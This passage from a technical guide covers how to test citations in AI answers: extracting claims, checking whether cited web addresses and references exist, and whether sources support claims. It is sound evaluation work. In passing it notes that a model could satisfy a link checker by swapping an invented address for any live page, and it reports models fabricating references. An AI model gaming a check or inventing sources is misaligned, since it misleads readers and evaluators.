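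Repetition gives some facts more weight than others. From one passage, SAFE extracted four separate claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one error would count three times. Restoring context before splitting can add to the repetition. When Wanner and colleagues did this, the same background appeared in sentence after sentence, and one biography yielded several versions of the claim that Dr. Dre was a rapper. CORE, a filter that removes repeated and uninformative claims, then cut the average list from 45 claims to 24 and lowered the FActScore by almost four points. With the other splitting methods, the score fell by at most about two and a half points.

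Splitting an answer into more claims does not necessarily make the check more accurate. Magomere and colleagues used the same small model to extract claims, first with FActScore's prompt and then with VeriScore's. It produced an average of 22.9 claims per item with FActScore's prompt and 8.3 with VeriScore's, and the final verdicts were more accurate with the shorter lists.

Lost qualifiers are harder to spot, because the shortened claim looks fine. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence describing a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a different Miller who designs buildings could seem to confirm it. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, they compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that had all its context restored.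 With evidence from Google Search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of claims from Claimify, the best of the four methods, and for up to 13% from the others. Some of those differences may come from the search results rather than the claim.

A checker can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a claim that can't be understood without its context. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper", then rejected it once the claim named Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. Restoring context more often had the opposite effect, changing 16% of verdicts from false to true and only 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. Restoring context can also introduce an error. In one case, the extractor added a different wrestler's real name to a true claim that a Mexican wrestler had begun his wrestling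 career, and the checker then rejected the claim.

Precision scores cannot detect omissions. If the extractor misses all ten unsupported claims in the worked case, precision rises to 1.00 and F1@K to 0.77. Precision also doesn't account for facts the model itself leaves out, and F1@K penalizes those omissions only when the total number of claims is low. An answer about a drug could list 64 true facts, leave out a fatal interaction, and still score 1.

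The only way to find claims the extractor missed is to compare its list with the answer. Bouchard and colleagues did this by hand for 15 answers, from which Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted 410 claims. All but one were faithful to the answer (99.8%). Another 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own, mostly because they still contained "he" or "it", and three claims were missing from the list. These results are very good, but the answers were biographies and short factual accounts of subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which are about the easiest texts to split. An extractor is more likely to drop a qualifier from reports that compare studies or hedge their conclusions.

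A tester can repeat the exercise on a dozen answers of the type under test, crossing off each checkable statement that appears in the extractor's list. It helps to read each answer to the end, because Min and colleagues found that facts were less often supported the later they appeared. A claim that the extractor misses near the end is therefore more likely than most to be wrong.

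## Checking that the cited source exists

Once every claim has its citation attached, the tester can check whether the cited sources exist. A program can request a cited web address directly, or search publication databases for a bibliographic reference (author, title, year and journal). It can also look up the names of software packages that a model recommends. These checks are easy to run, but a failed one is hard to interpret, because a real page may fail to load and a database may lack a real paper.

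### Web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use a procedure that any tester can copy. A program extracts every web address from the answer and sends it a HEAD request, which returns a response code without the page itself. If the server rejects the request, the program requests the whole page. It identifies itself as an ordinary browser because many sites block automated visitors. For each address that fails, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for a copy from any date. A failed address counts as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

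A code of 200 means that the server returned a page, and 404 means that it found nothing at that address. Other codes are less clear, so Rao and colleagues took 600 addresses that had returned neither code and opened them in an automated browser.

| First response | Addresses | Page or site works | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 (access refused) | 383 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 429 (too many requests) | 110 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
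| No connection | 65 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Other codes | 42 | 23.8% | 76.2% |

A 403 usually comes from an academic publisher that blocks programs, so it would be a mistake to count it as either a dead link or a pass. In 84% of the 403 cases, the browser was blocked too, by a paywall or a bot check, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. An invented article on the same site might get the same refusal. Looking up the title in a database is a better check for such addresses.

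How researchers count the pages of a single site can change the dead-link rate. GPT-5.1 cited 15,273 Reddit pages, 18% of all the addresses it gave, and Reddit blocks programs that send many requests. Rao and colleagues checked some of these pages by hand and then counted all the Reddit pages as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have given a rate of 26.7%.

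A site can return a status code of 200 even when the cited page does not exist. Some sites return it with a "not found" page, and others redirect every unknown address to the home page. The program should therefore compare the page's title with the title in the citation.

### How many addresses are invented

Rao and colleagues applied the procedure to the addresses cited in two collections of answers. They report 53,090 addresses in the first collection, but the ten systems in their results account for only 23,269. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead with no archive copy. The second collection has 168,021 addresses, which three models cited in answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields. About 8% of those were dead, with rates from 5% in business to 11% in theology. All of the models are now several releases old.

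The two deep research agents in the study invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models that run a single search. This gap reflects Google's agent more than agents in general. Google's agent supplied 73% of the two agents' addresses, and 13.3% of those it supplied were invented. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Whether a dead link has an archive copy can also suggest why it fails. About 65% of the dead addresses from OpenAI's agent had a copy, as one would expect if the agent had searched an out-of-date index. None of the roughly 110 dead addresses from four OpenAI search models had one, so those models may have been generating addresses from memory.

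A missing archive copy does not prove that an address was invented. The Wayback Machine covers only part of the web, so a real page that disappeared before the archive visited it is counted as invented. This error can only raise the invented rate. Rao and colleagues acknowledge it in a footnote but still call their rates lower bounds. Elsewhere they argue that gaps in the archive make invented addresses look stale, which is wrong because an address looks stale only when the archive has a copy. An invented address should rarely have one, though the archive may have saved a site's error page. Their better argument is that leaving 403 responses out of the dead links lowers the rate, since a few of those pages may be dead or invented. But they have no estimate of how many real pages the archive missed, so the net direction of the error is unknown, and "dead, no archive copy" would be a safer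 label than "hallucinated".

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released the check as a small program called urlhealth, which a model can call while it writes. It classifies each address as live (code 200), dead (404 with an archived copy), likely hallucinated (404 without one) or unknown (anything else). They let three models use it on 435 questions, and the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

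These figures leave out the "unknown" addresses, which were 10% to 20% of the total. If 11% of those are dead, as in the browser test, the rate rises by about one percentage point for Gemini and two for each of the others. The results also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's proposed addresses as likely hallucinated, perhaps because that count includes addresses the model later dropped. The tool clearly helps, but "below 1%" is too optimistic.

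The tool also helps only if the model acts on its verdicts. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing the same bad addresses for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still broken. A stronger model could pass the tool's check by replacing an invented address with any live page, whether or not that page supports the claim, so the tester should rerun the support check after such a repair.

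### Bibliographic references

A program that checks references first parses each one into its title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and identifier. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's record. The program then looks for a matching record. CiteTracer, the checker in Li, Lin and Ma (2026), *Source or It Didn't Happen*, starts with the places that take the least work to search. It tries its store of already verified references, then any link or DOI in the reference, then eight publication databases at once, and finally a web search. It stops as soon as it finds a record that confirms the reference, and rejects the reference only if every search fails.

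A reference can be wrong even when a paper with its title exists. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found two bad references in one computing education paper. One cites "Conversing with Copilot", dated 2024. A paper with that title exists, but it came out in 2023 and three other people wrote it, so someone who searched only for the title would have accepted the reference. The other reference's title appears nowhere in the literature, and its page range starts at page 36 of a volume in which no article begins on that page.

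A working identifier doesn't prove that the cited source exists. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, and their ID numbers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, led to unrelated papers. The program therefore has to compare the record each number leads to with the rest of the reference.

Checkers differ in how much disagreement they tolerate. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, use an all-or-nothing rule:

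*S* = *T* × *A* × *U* × *V* × *Y*

The factors stand for title, authors, address or identifier, venue and year. Each is 1 if the field is consistent with the record and 0 otherwise, and the reference counts as real only if *S* is 1. The title must match strictly, but the author rule allows the usual variations in names, and the venue and year rules allow for a preprint (a paper posted before journal publication) that later appeared in a journal. A single zero makes the product zero, so a real paper cited with the wrong journal is labelled "fake", just like a paper that does not exist.

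A wrong detail in a citation needs correcting, whereas a citation to a nonexistent source leaves the claim without a source. CiteTracer identifies the wrong field and has a third verdict, "potential", for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, such as an author's nickname, a blog post that no publication database would list, or a page number that no public record gives.

The record itself may be faulty. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author lists seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing publisher. In 229 cases, the ACM's stored copy of the reference was garbled but the printed version was correct. Another 188 were acceptable variants. Only 225 had real errors in the author list, and most of those left out an author.

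### Gaps in the database

A reference also fails the lookup if the database doesn't contain the work. Suppose that a share *b* of references are invented and that the database lacks a share *m* of the real ones. The measured rate of "invented" references will then be

*r* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*

If 1% of citations are invented and the database lacks 15% of the real ones, the measured rate of invented citations is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%, and nearly all of that is real citations missing from the database.

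*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows this with 400 answers by four commercial models to questions about Ukrainian law. The database consisted of citations extracted from court decisions, and an article of law counted as real if at least one of those decisions cited it. When the database held about 467,000 citations, 15% to 21% of each model's citations looked hallucinated. Ten weeks later it had grown to 331 million citations, and only 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations in the same answers looked hallucinated.

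The small database lacked whole stretches of the law. One answer cited the six consecutive articles on customs offences, and all six were counted as invented. Ovcharov checked 54 of the citations missing from the small database against a separate register of legislation, and all of them were real. These 54 came from a fifth system, which searches court decisions before it answers. Ovcharov also simulated randomly removing records from the large database until it was the size of the small one. This reproduced the early scores to within about two percentage points, so the missing records were enough to explain them.

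Only four citations failed the check against the large database. Two were invented, one of them article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. Another was a real article that no court decision in the collection cites. The last may be a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not establish that. Four failures were too few to distinguish the four models, and the differences found with the small database weren't statistically reliable either.

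A tester can estimate *m* by running the same procedure on a few hundred references from the same field and period that are known to be real. The share that fails is the false-flag rate for that kind of reference. It also makes sense to keep a dated copy of the database. Ovcharov can't repeat the first measurement because a routine update overwrote the smaller version.

Databases can also list works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. An invented reference can therefore pass a lookup if several authors have copied it. A publisher's page or the text itself is better evidence that a work exists than an entry based only on citations.

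### Invented references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues used a baseline to account for gaps in the databases. They searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and clean up badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest. The share still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it as hallucination.

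By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law preprints). If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method produces an estimate for the collections as a whole and can't identify which references are invented.

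A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. It counted a reference as fabricated if its details didn't match the identifier and the work wasn't in any of four databases. An AI model helped separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025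 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works.

Both audits found a rise in invented references, but they disagree on its size. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* audit found in three years of open-access papers. This is probably partly because the *Lancet* team skipped references without a PubMed identifier, which made-up references may well lack. The team also estimated how many of its flags were right, but not how many fabrications it missed. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues, however, includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022.

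Both audits found the sharpest increase from mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading, and Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the increase, but neither audit proves this or shows who or what invented a particular reference. The *Lancet* team also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake papers) as possible causes.

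These audits don't measure how often chatbots invent references, since authors may have removed some before publication. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a spot check of five has a 10% chance of finding it, so a program should check the whole list.

### How reliable are reference checkers?

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 "problematic".

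| Checker | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Catch rate | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were useless in this test. It is designed for papers in the format of one family of language-processing conferences, which may explain part of the failure. Badalova and Mayr attribute the checkers' errors mainly to badly extracted references and gaps in the databases.

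In the test, 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags were right, or 47%. That share depends on how many references are bad to begin with (the *base rate*). Suppose that a tester runs RefChecker on 10,000 references of which 1% are fabricated, and that its two rates stay the same:

| | References | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 100 | 97 |
| Sound | 9,900 | about 5,020 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 5,117 |

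Only 97 of some 5,100 flags would be correct, or about 1 in 53. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 51% to about 1%. The checker would still halve the manual work, because only three of the roughly 4,900 references it passes would be fabricated.

Fabricated references are usually much more common in text straight from a model without search access. If half of the 10,000 references were fabricated, about two-thirds of the flags would be right. A tester therefore can't assume that flags are equally reliable for different kinds of text.

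The test set was small and atypical. Nearly a third of its references were problematic, and 26 of those 33 came from one document. "Problematic" also covers wrong details in references to real works, so RefChecker could catch invented references at a different rate. The calculation shows how much the base rate matters, but its exact figures don't reliably predict how RefChecker will perform elsewhere.

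### What multi-agent checkers add

Some newer checkers divide the work among several AI agents. In CiteAudit, one agent reads the reference from the PDF, another looks for it among references already verified, a third searches the web, a fourth searches scholarly sources, and a fifth compares the fields and decides whether the reference is valid. The main advantage is that the system searches the open web as well as fixed databases, so a gap in one source matters less. Shi and colleagues tested it on 3,356 references from real manuscripts. It caught 444 of the 467 bad ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 good ones (5%).

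That is a large improvement on a false-flag rate of 51%, although the two tests used different references and CiteAudit built its own. At a base rate of 1%, about 95 of 606 flags, or roughly one in six, would be correct, so a person would still have to review every flag.

CiteAudit accepts a reference without any search if it is similar enough to one in the system's memory (a score above 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). This shortcut looks risky, because a reference to a known paper with one author changed could well score that high.

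Shi and colleagues also tested general models, and their results show that tidy test data can be misleading. They built a second test set from clean bibliographic entries, altering some to make fakes. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 good references in that set, but it flagged 1,379 of 2,889 references from real manuscripts, which had gaps and odd formatting. The general models did not reliably run a search even when told to, and without looking a reference up, a model can judge only whether it seems plausible.

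CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. That set contained no valid references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag valid ones in real papers. Li and colleagues measured this false-alarm rate only on references they had constructed themselves.

Comparing the output of several models is an easier way to decide which references to check first. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 references from ten models. When at least three models gave the same reference, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Fabricated references also tended to list fewer authors, so a short author list is another clue. But agreement between models probably favors famous works, and only one model may cite a real but obscure paper.

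A person still has to make the final decision on a flagged reference. Denny and colleagues started with 464 suspicious references and searched for each by hand. If they found no credible record, a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' pages and the web again. They called a reference hallucinated only if these searches failed and it contained something demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 3 references met that standard in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

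## Checking that the source supports the claim

Once a cited source is known to exist, the tester fetches the page, finds the passages relevant to the claim, compares them with the claim and gives a verdict. Most research concerns the comparison, but a mistake in fetching the page or finding the passages also leads to a wrong verdict.

### From the page to a verdict

When a tester tries to download a cited article, the result may be a paywall notice or an empty page. Marking the claim unsupported would then count the tester's failed download against the system. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, the judge model can therefore answer "insufficient material", and its instructions rule out treating a failed download as a contradiction. The judge model also can't use a better source that the tester found elsewhere to make up for a bad citation.

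Long pages are expensive to check, so in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how deep research agents revise their reports, a small model summarises each cited page and the judge model receives only the summary. A summary can easily omit the date, figure or condition that the citation was meant to support. Extracting the relevant passages word for word seems safer.

For the comparison, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave their judge model a version of the "according to this source" test described earlier, with three possible verdicts:

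- **Full support:** the source supports all the information in the statement.
- **Partial support:** the source supports some of it, but other parts are missing.
- **No support:** the source does not support any part of it.

Partial support is easy to mistake for full support. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a sentence summarizing an interview states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagrees about labor but accepts that airlines can't control the weather, so the interview supports only three of the sentence's four facts.

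### Citation recall and precision

Two scores summarize these verdicts for the whole answer. They became standard through two 2023 works, the ALCE benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues and a study of generative search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues.

*Citation recall* is the share of claims that their own citations support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim to which the answer attaches them. For the library answer, the verdicts are:

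| Claim | Citation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1912 | 1 | Full support |
| Ada Finch designed it | 1 | No support |
| It draws 40,000 visitors a year | 2 | No support (the page does not exist) |

One claim in three has support, so citation recall is 1/3. One citation in three supports its claim, so citation precision is also 1/3.

Precision and recall are equal here only because every claim has exactly one citation. If the answer had given no citation for the architect, precision would rise to 1/2. If it had added a second, irrelevant citation for the opening year, precision would fall to 1/4. Recall would stay at 1/3 in both cases. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving out doubtful citations, which doesn't help a reader check the claim.

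Thakur and colleagues give half credit for partial support. If an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation, its weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.50. However, an answer whose sentences are all partly supported gets the same score as one with half its sentences fully supported and half unsupported, so evaluators should also publish how many sentences received each verdict.

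Recall also depends on which statements need a citation. A statement like "You asked about the library" doesn't need one, and neither does simple arithmetic on figures already cited. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) leaves such statements out and scores the rest in two ways, either penalising uncited statements or ignoring them. LongCite-8B, a small model trained to give citations, scored 0.56 when uncited statements were penalised and 0.85 when they were ignored. The higher score describes the citations a reader sees, while the lower one also reflects how much the model left uncited.

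### How the checkers work

An *entailment classifier* is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a citation, a program joins the cited passages into one text and uses the classifier to test whether the claim follows from it. If the result is "contradicts" or "neither", the claim counts as unsupported. *MiniCheck* argues that the usual training sets for these classifiers are too simple for this purpose, because a sentence from a language model often combines several facts, and the evidence for them may be spread over a whole document.

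*MiniCheck* trained small checkers on examples designed to be difficult. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that prove the fact only when combined. For example, to prove that the Harrow Street library is older than the town hall, one sentence could give the library's opening year and the other the town hall's. GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all the sentences and supported the claim, and other documents that each left out one sentence and so did not support it. A second method started with real documents and deleted their sentences one at a time. The best checker trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. It scores each claim and accepts those above 0.5. It has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

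The latest checkers of this kind are *decision models*, which several companies released in 2026. They answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text.

A judge model needs no special training, because the tester writes the standard into the prompt, where it is easy to change. But the model can report evidence that isn't in the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) guard against this by making the model first copy out the supporting passages. The procedure then checks that each passage appears word for word in the supplied text, and the model decides whether the passages support the sentence. With six possible verdicts, this procedure matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences.

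Some published scores for "citation attribution" don't measure whether a source supports a claim. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system picks the paper that a human author cited in the same place, so a citation can fail the test and still support the claim. Its system picked that paper 68% of the time and people picked it 69% of the time, which shows how often a different paper seems to fit.

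### How accurate they are now

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with MiniCheck, now contains 11 sets of claims that people have compared with source documents. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give these results for November 2026:

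| Checker | Average of 11 sets | News summaries (CNN) | Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% |

The last three are decision models. GauntletScore, developed by Hobbs and Hinson's company, combines two decision models and a general frontier model, and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. The original MiniCheck models and simple entailment classifiers have fallen behind the leaders. Xu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of citations and found a correlation of 0.41 for a classifier and 0.61 for a support check using GPT-4o.

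The average doesn't show which type of error is more common. When Hobbs and Hinson used their two decision models separately, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

A checker's average score also hides large differences between kinds of text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev with the frontier model Astra on about 45 claims from each set. Their averages were 0.6 points apart, but Jev led by 14 points on ExpertQA and Astra led by 20 on the news summaries. The exact gaps are unreliable with so few claims per set, but the average is clearly a poor guide to how well a checker will do on one kind of document.

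The results for ExpertQA are hard to interpret. Current checkers score about 60% on it, yet *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports 84.4 for o3-mini, a much older model. Checkers are unlikely to have become that much worse, so the two results probably come from different claims, labels or scoring. A tester should check that all three are the same before comparing scores on a benchmark like this.

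### Working links and unsupported claims

The study by Onweller and colleagues, published in May 2026, is one of the most striking on support in deep research reports. They gave 14 models a search tool, had them write reports with citations and scored every pair of sentence and cited page. Some of the results were:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
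| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. Among the 11 frontier models, at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the share that supported the sentence citing them ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages will therefore greatly overestimate how well the sources support the text.

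In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of times the agent could call its search tools. The table shows the share of pairs with support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues describe this as an average fall of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. It averages two very different results, a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

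The method could have made support look worse than it was. It counted absent or uncertain facts as failures, so GPT-5.4's 48% doesn't mean that the pages contradicted the other 52%. The judge model may also not have received the whole page. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). They don't mention a cut for the support check, but their pseudocode passes the same page content to both checks, so it is unclear whether the cut applied. If it did, any claim taken from past that point would have failed. Anyone who reuses the method should send the full page, or at least recheck the failures with it.

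Scores might also fall with more tool calls because agents cite more pages per sentence. The parser pairs a whole sentence with each of its citations, so a well-sourced sentence that draws on several pages can fail on every pair. An agent that cites one page per sentence with two tool calls but three with 150 could score lower for that reason alone. Onweller and colleagues don't report the number of citations per sentence, so we can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

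The samples also appear to be small. The paper reports 130 questions, but several of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30. It doesn't give the number of pairs at each search depth, but Claude Opus 4.6's scores at ten tool calls (92.3% working links and 74.4% support) are consistent with 39 pairs, which would give the support score a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is probably too large to be chance, but the smaller changes in the table could be.

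Onweller and colleagues don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people in their review of 50 to 100 verdicts. If the model had been right on 90 of 100, its true accuracy could have been from about 83% to 95%.

Other studies back up the main finding that cited pages are often on the right topic but don't support the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues checked sentences against the material that each part of a deep research system had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the part that writes the final report made a mistake in 31% of the sentences tested, and most of these mistakes concerned citations. Telling that part to avoid uncited information and giving it the original snippets instead of another model's notes raised citation recall by 5%. All the models that Onweller and colleagues tested are now several releases old, but newer models still have the problem. Hobbs and Hinson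 cite an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document. The evidence that more searching causes worse support is much weaker, because it comes from two models and one way of pairing sentences with pages.

### Human and model verdicts compared

The best comparison of human and model judges comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 Thakur and colleagues used 45 systems' answers to 36 questions. For about 11,000 sentences from these answers, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited gave full, partial or no support.

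When the assessors worked from scratch, they gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 56% of pairs. Agreement rose to 72% on another group of questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict first and could change it. Some of that increase probably comes from assessors accepting a verdict that they would not have reached on their own.

The distribution of verdicts in the from-scratch condition shows where they differed:

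| Verdict | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

In 15% of all pairs, GPT-4o judged that the passage partially supported the sentence, while the assessor saw no support. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to do this when the passage shared the sentence's theme but contained none of its facts. It also sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. The assessors' mistakes were overlooking facts in the middle or at the end of a passage and, it seems, occasionally relying on what they already knew about the subject.

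Partial support is also a very broad category, covering both a sentence with one unsupported detail and a sentence with one supported detail. Splitting sentences into claims first should make partial-support verdicts rarer. If a tester needs a yes-or-no result, it is better to count only full support as a yes. On the 2024 figures, this would give support rates of 41% from the assessors' verdicts and 46% from GPT-4o's. Counting partial support as well would raise the rates to 65% and 82%.

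Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. In the from-scratch group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. This is good evidence against treating one person's verdict as the truth, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o is reliable, because one more person's opinion settled each case and the sample left out every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor had made the same mistake.

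In 2025 the judge model was the open model GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares its verdicts with those of NIST's assessors on 17 long questions. The model ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors, but it gave a higher weighted recall to all 55 systems that both had judged. The median was 0.56 from the model and 0.41 from the assessors. For one system the gap was much wider, 0.68 against 0.41. A judge model like this can help a developer choose between two versions of a system, but its percentages need correcting against gold labels before a tester publishes them as the real rate of support, as the section on measuring the checker explains.

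The 2025 results also show why support should be reported alongside a measure of content. An answer that stays very close to its sources is easy to support but may be of little use. The system with the best support score from the assessors, 0.84, covered only 6% of the information essential to a good answer. The system that covered the most, 39%, had a weighted recall of 0.36.

### Several sources and long documents

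Some claims need more than one source. If one page gives the library's opening year and another gives the town hall's, neither alone supports the claim that the library is older. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim only if at least one document supports it by itself, so its standard procedure would reject this one. TREC's assessors judged only the first cited passage, which causes the same problem.

Giving the checker all the cited sources at once solves the problem for citation recall. Precision is harder because each page fails when judged alone. A reasonable rule is to remove one citation at a time and count it as useful if the remaining sources no longer support the claim. Both pages in the example would pass, but a third page about the library's architecture would not. When sources are combined, though, a judge model may fill a gap between them with its own knowledge. The prompt in *CompareDR*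 allows several sources to support a claim jointly but prohibits the judge model from inferring missing premises.

An answer may also cite only some of the sources it needs. Hirsch and colleagues call this "insufficient citations" and treat it separately from hallucination, because the system had the evidence and adding a citation fixes the problem. A tester who sees only the final answer can't tell the two apart and can report only that the cited pages don't fully support the claim.

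Long documents are another weak point. The six decision models with the highest averages scored only 64% to 68% on the news summaries, where the checker has to compare several sentences with a full article. GauntletScore, which breaks each claim into parts and checks each part separately, scored 76%. It had little or no lead on the other ten sets, so the extra steps seem to help mainly with long texts.

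### Legal citations

Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court decision, which allows a very strict test of whether the source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, August 2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and introduced errors. The altered citation pointed to an unrelated case in the easy version and to the wrong page of the right case in the hard version. A judge model received the passage containing the citation, along with the text of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether that text supported the point.

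The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong page usually dealt with the same dispute and often the same law, and the models treated this overlap as support.

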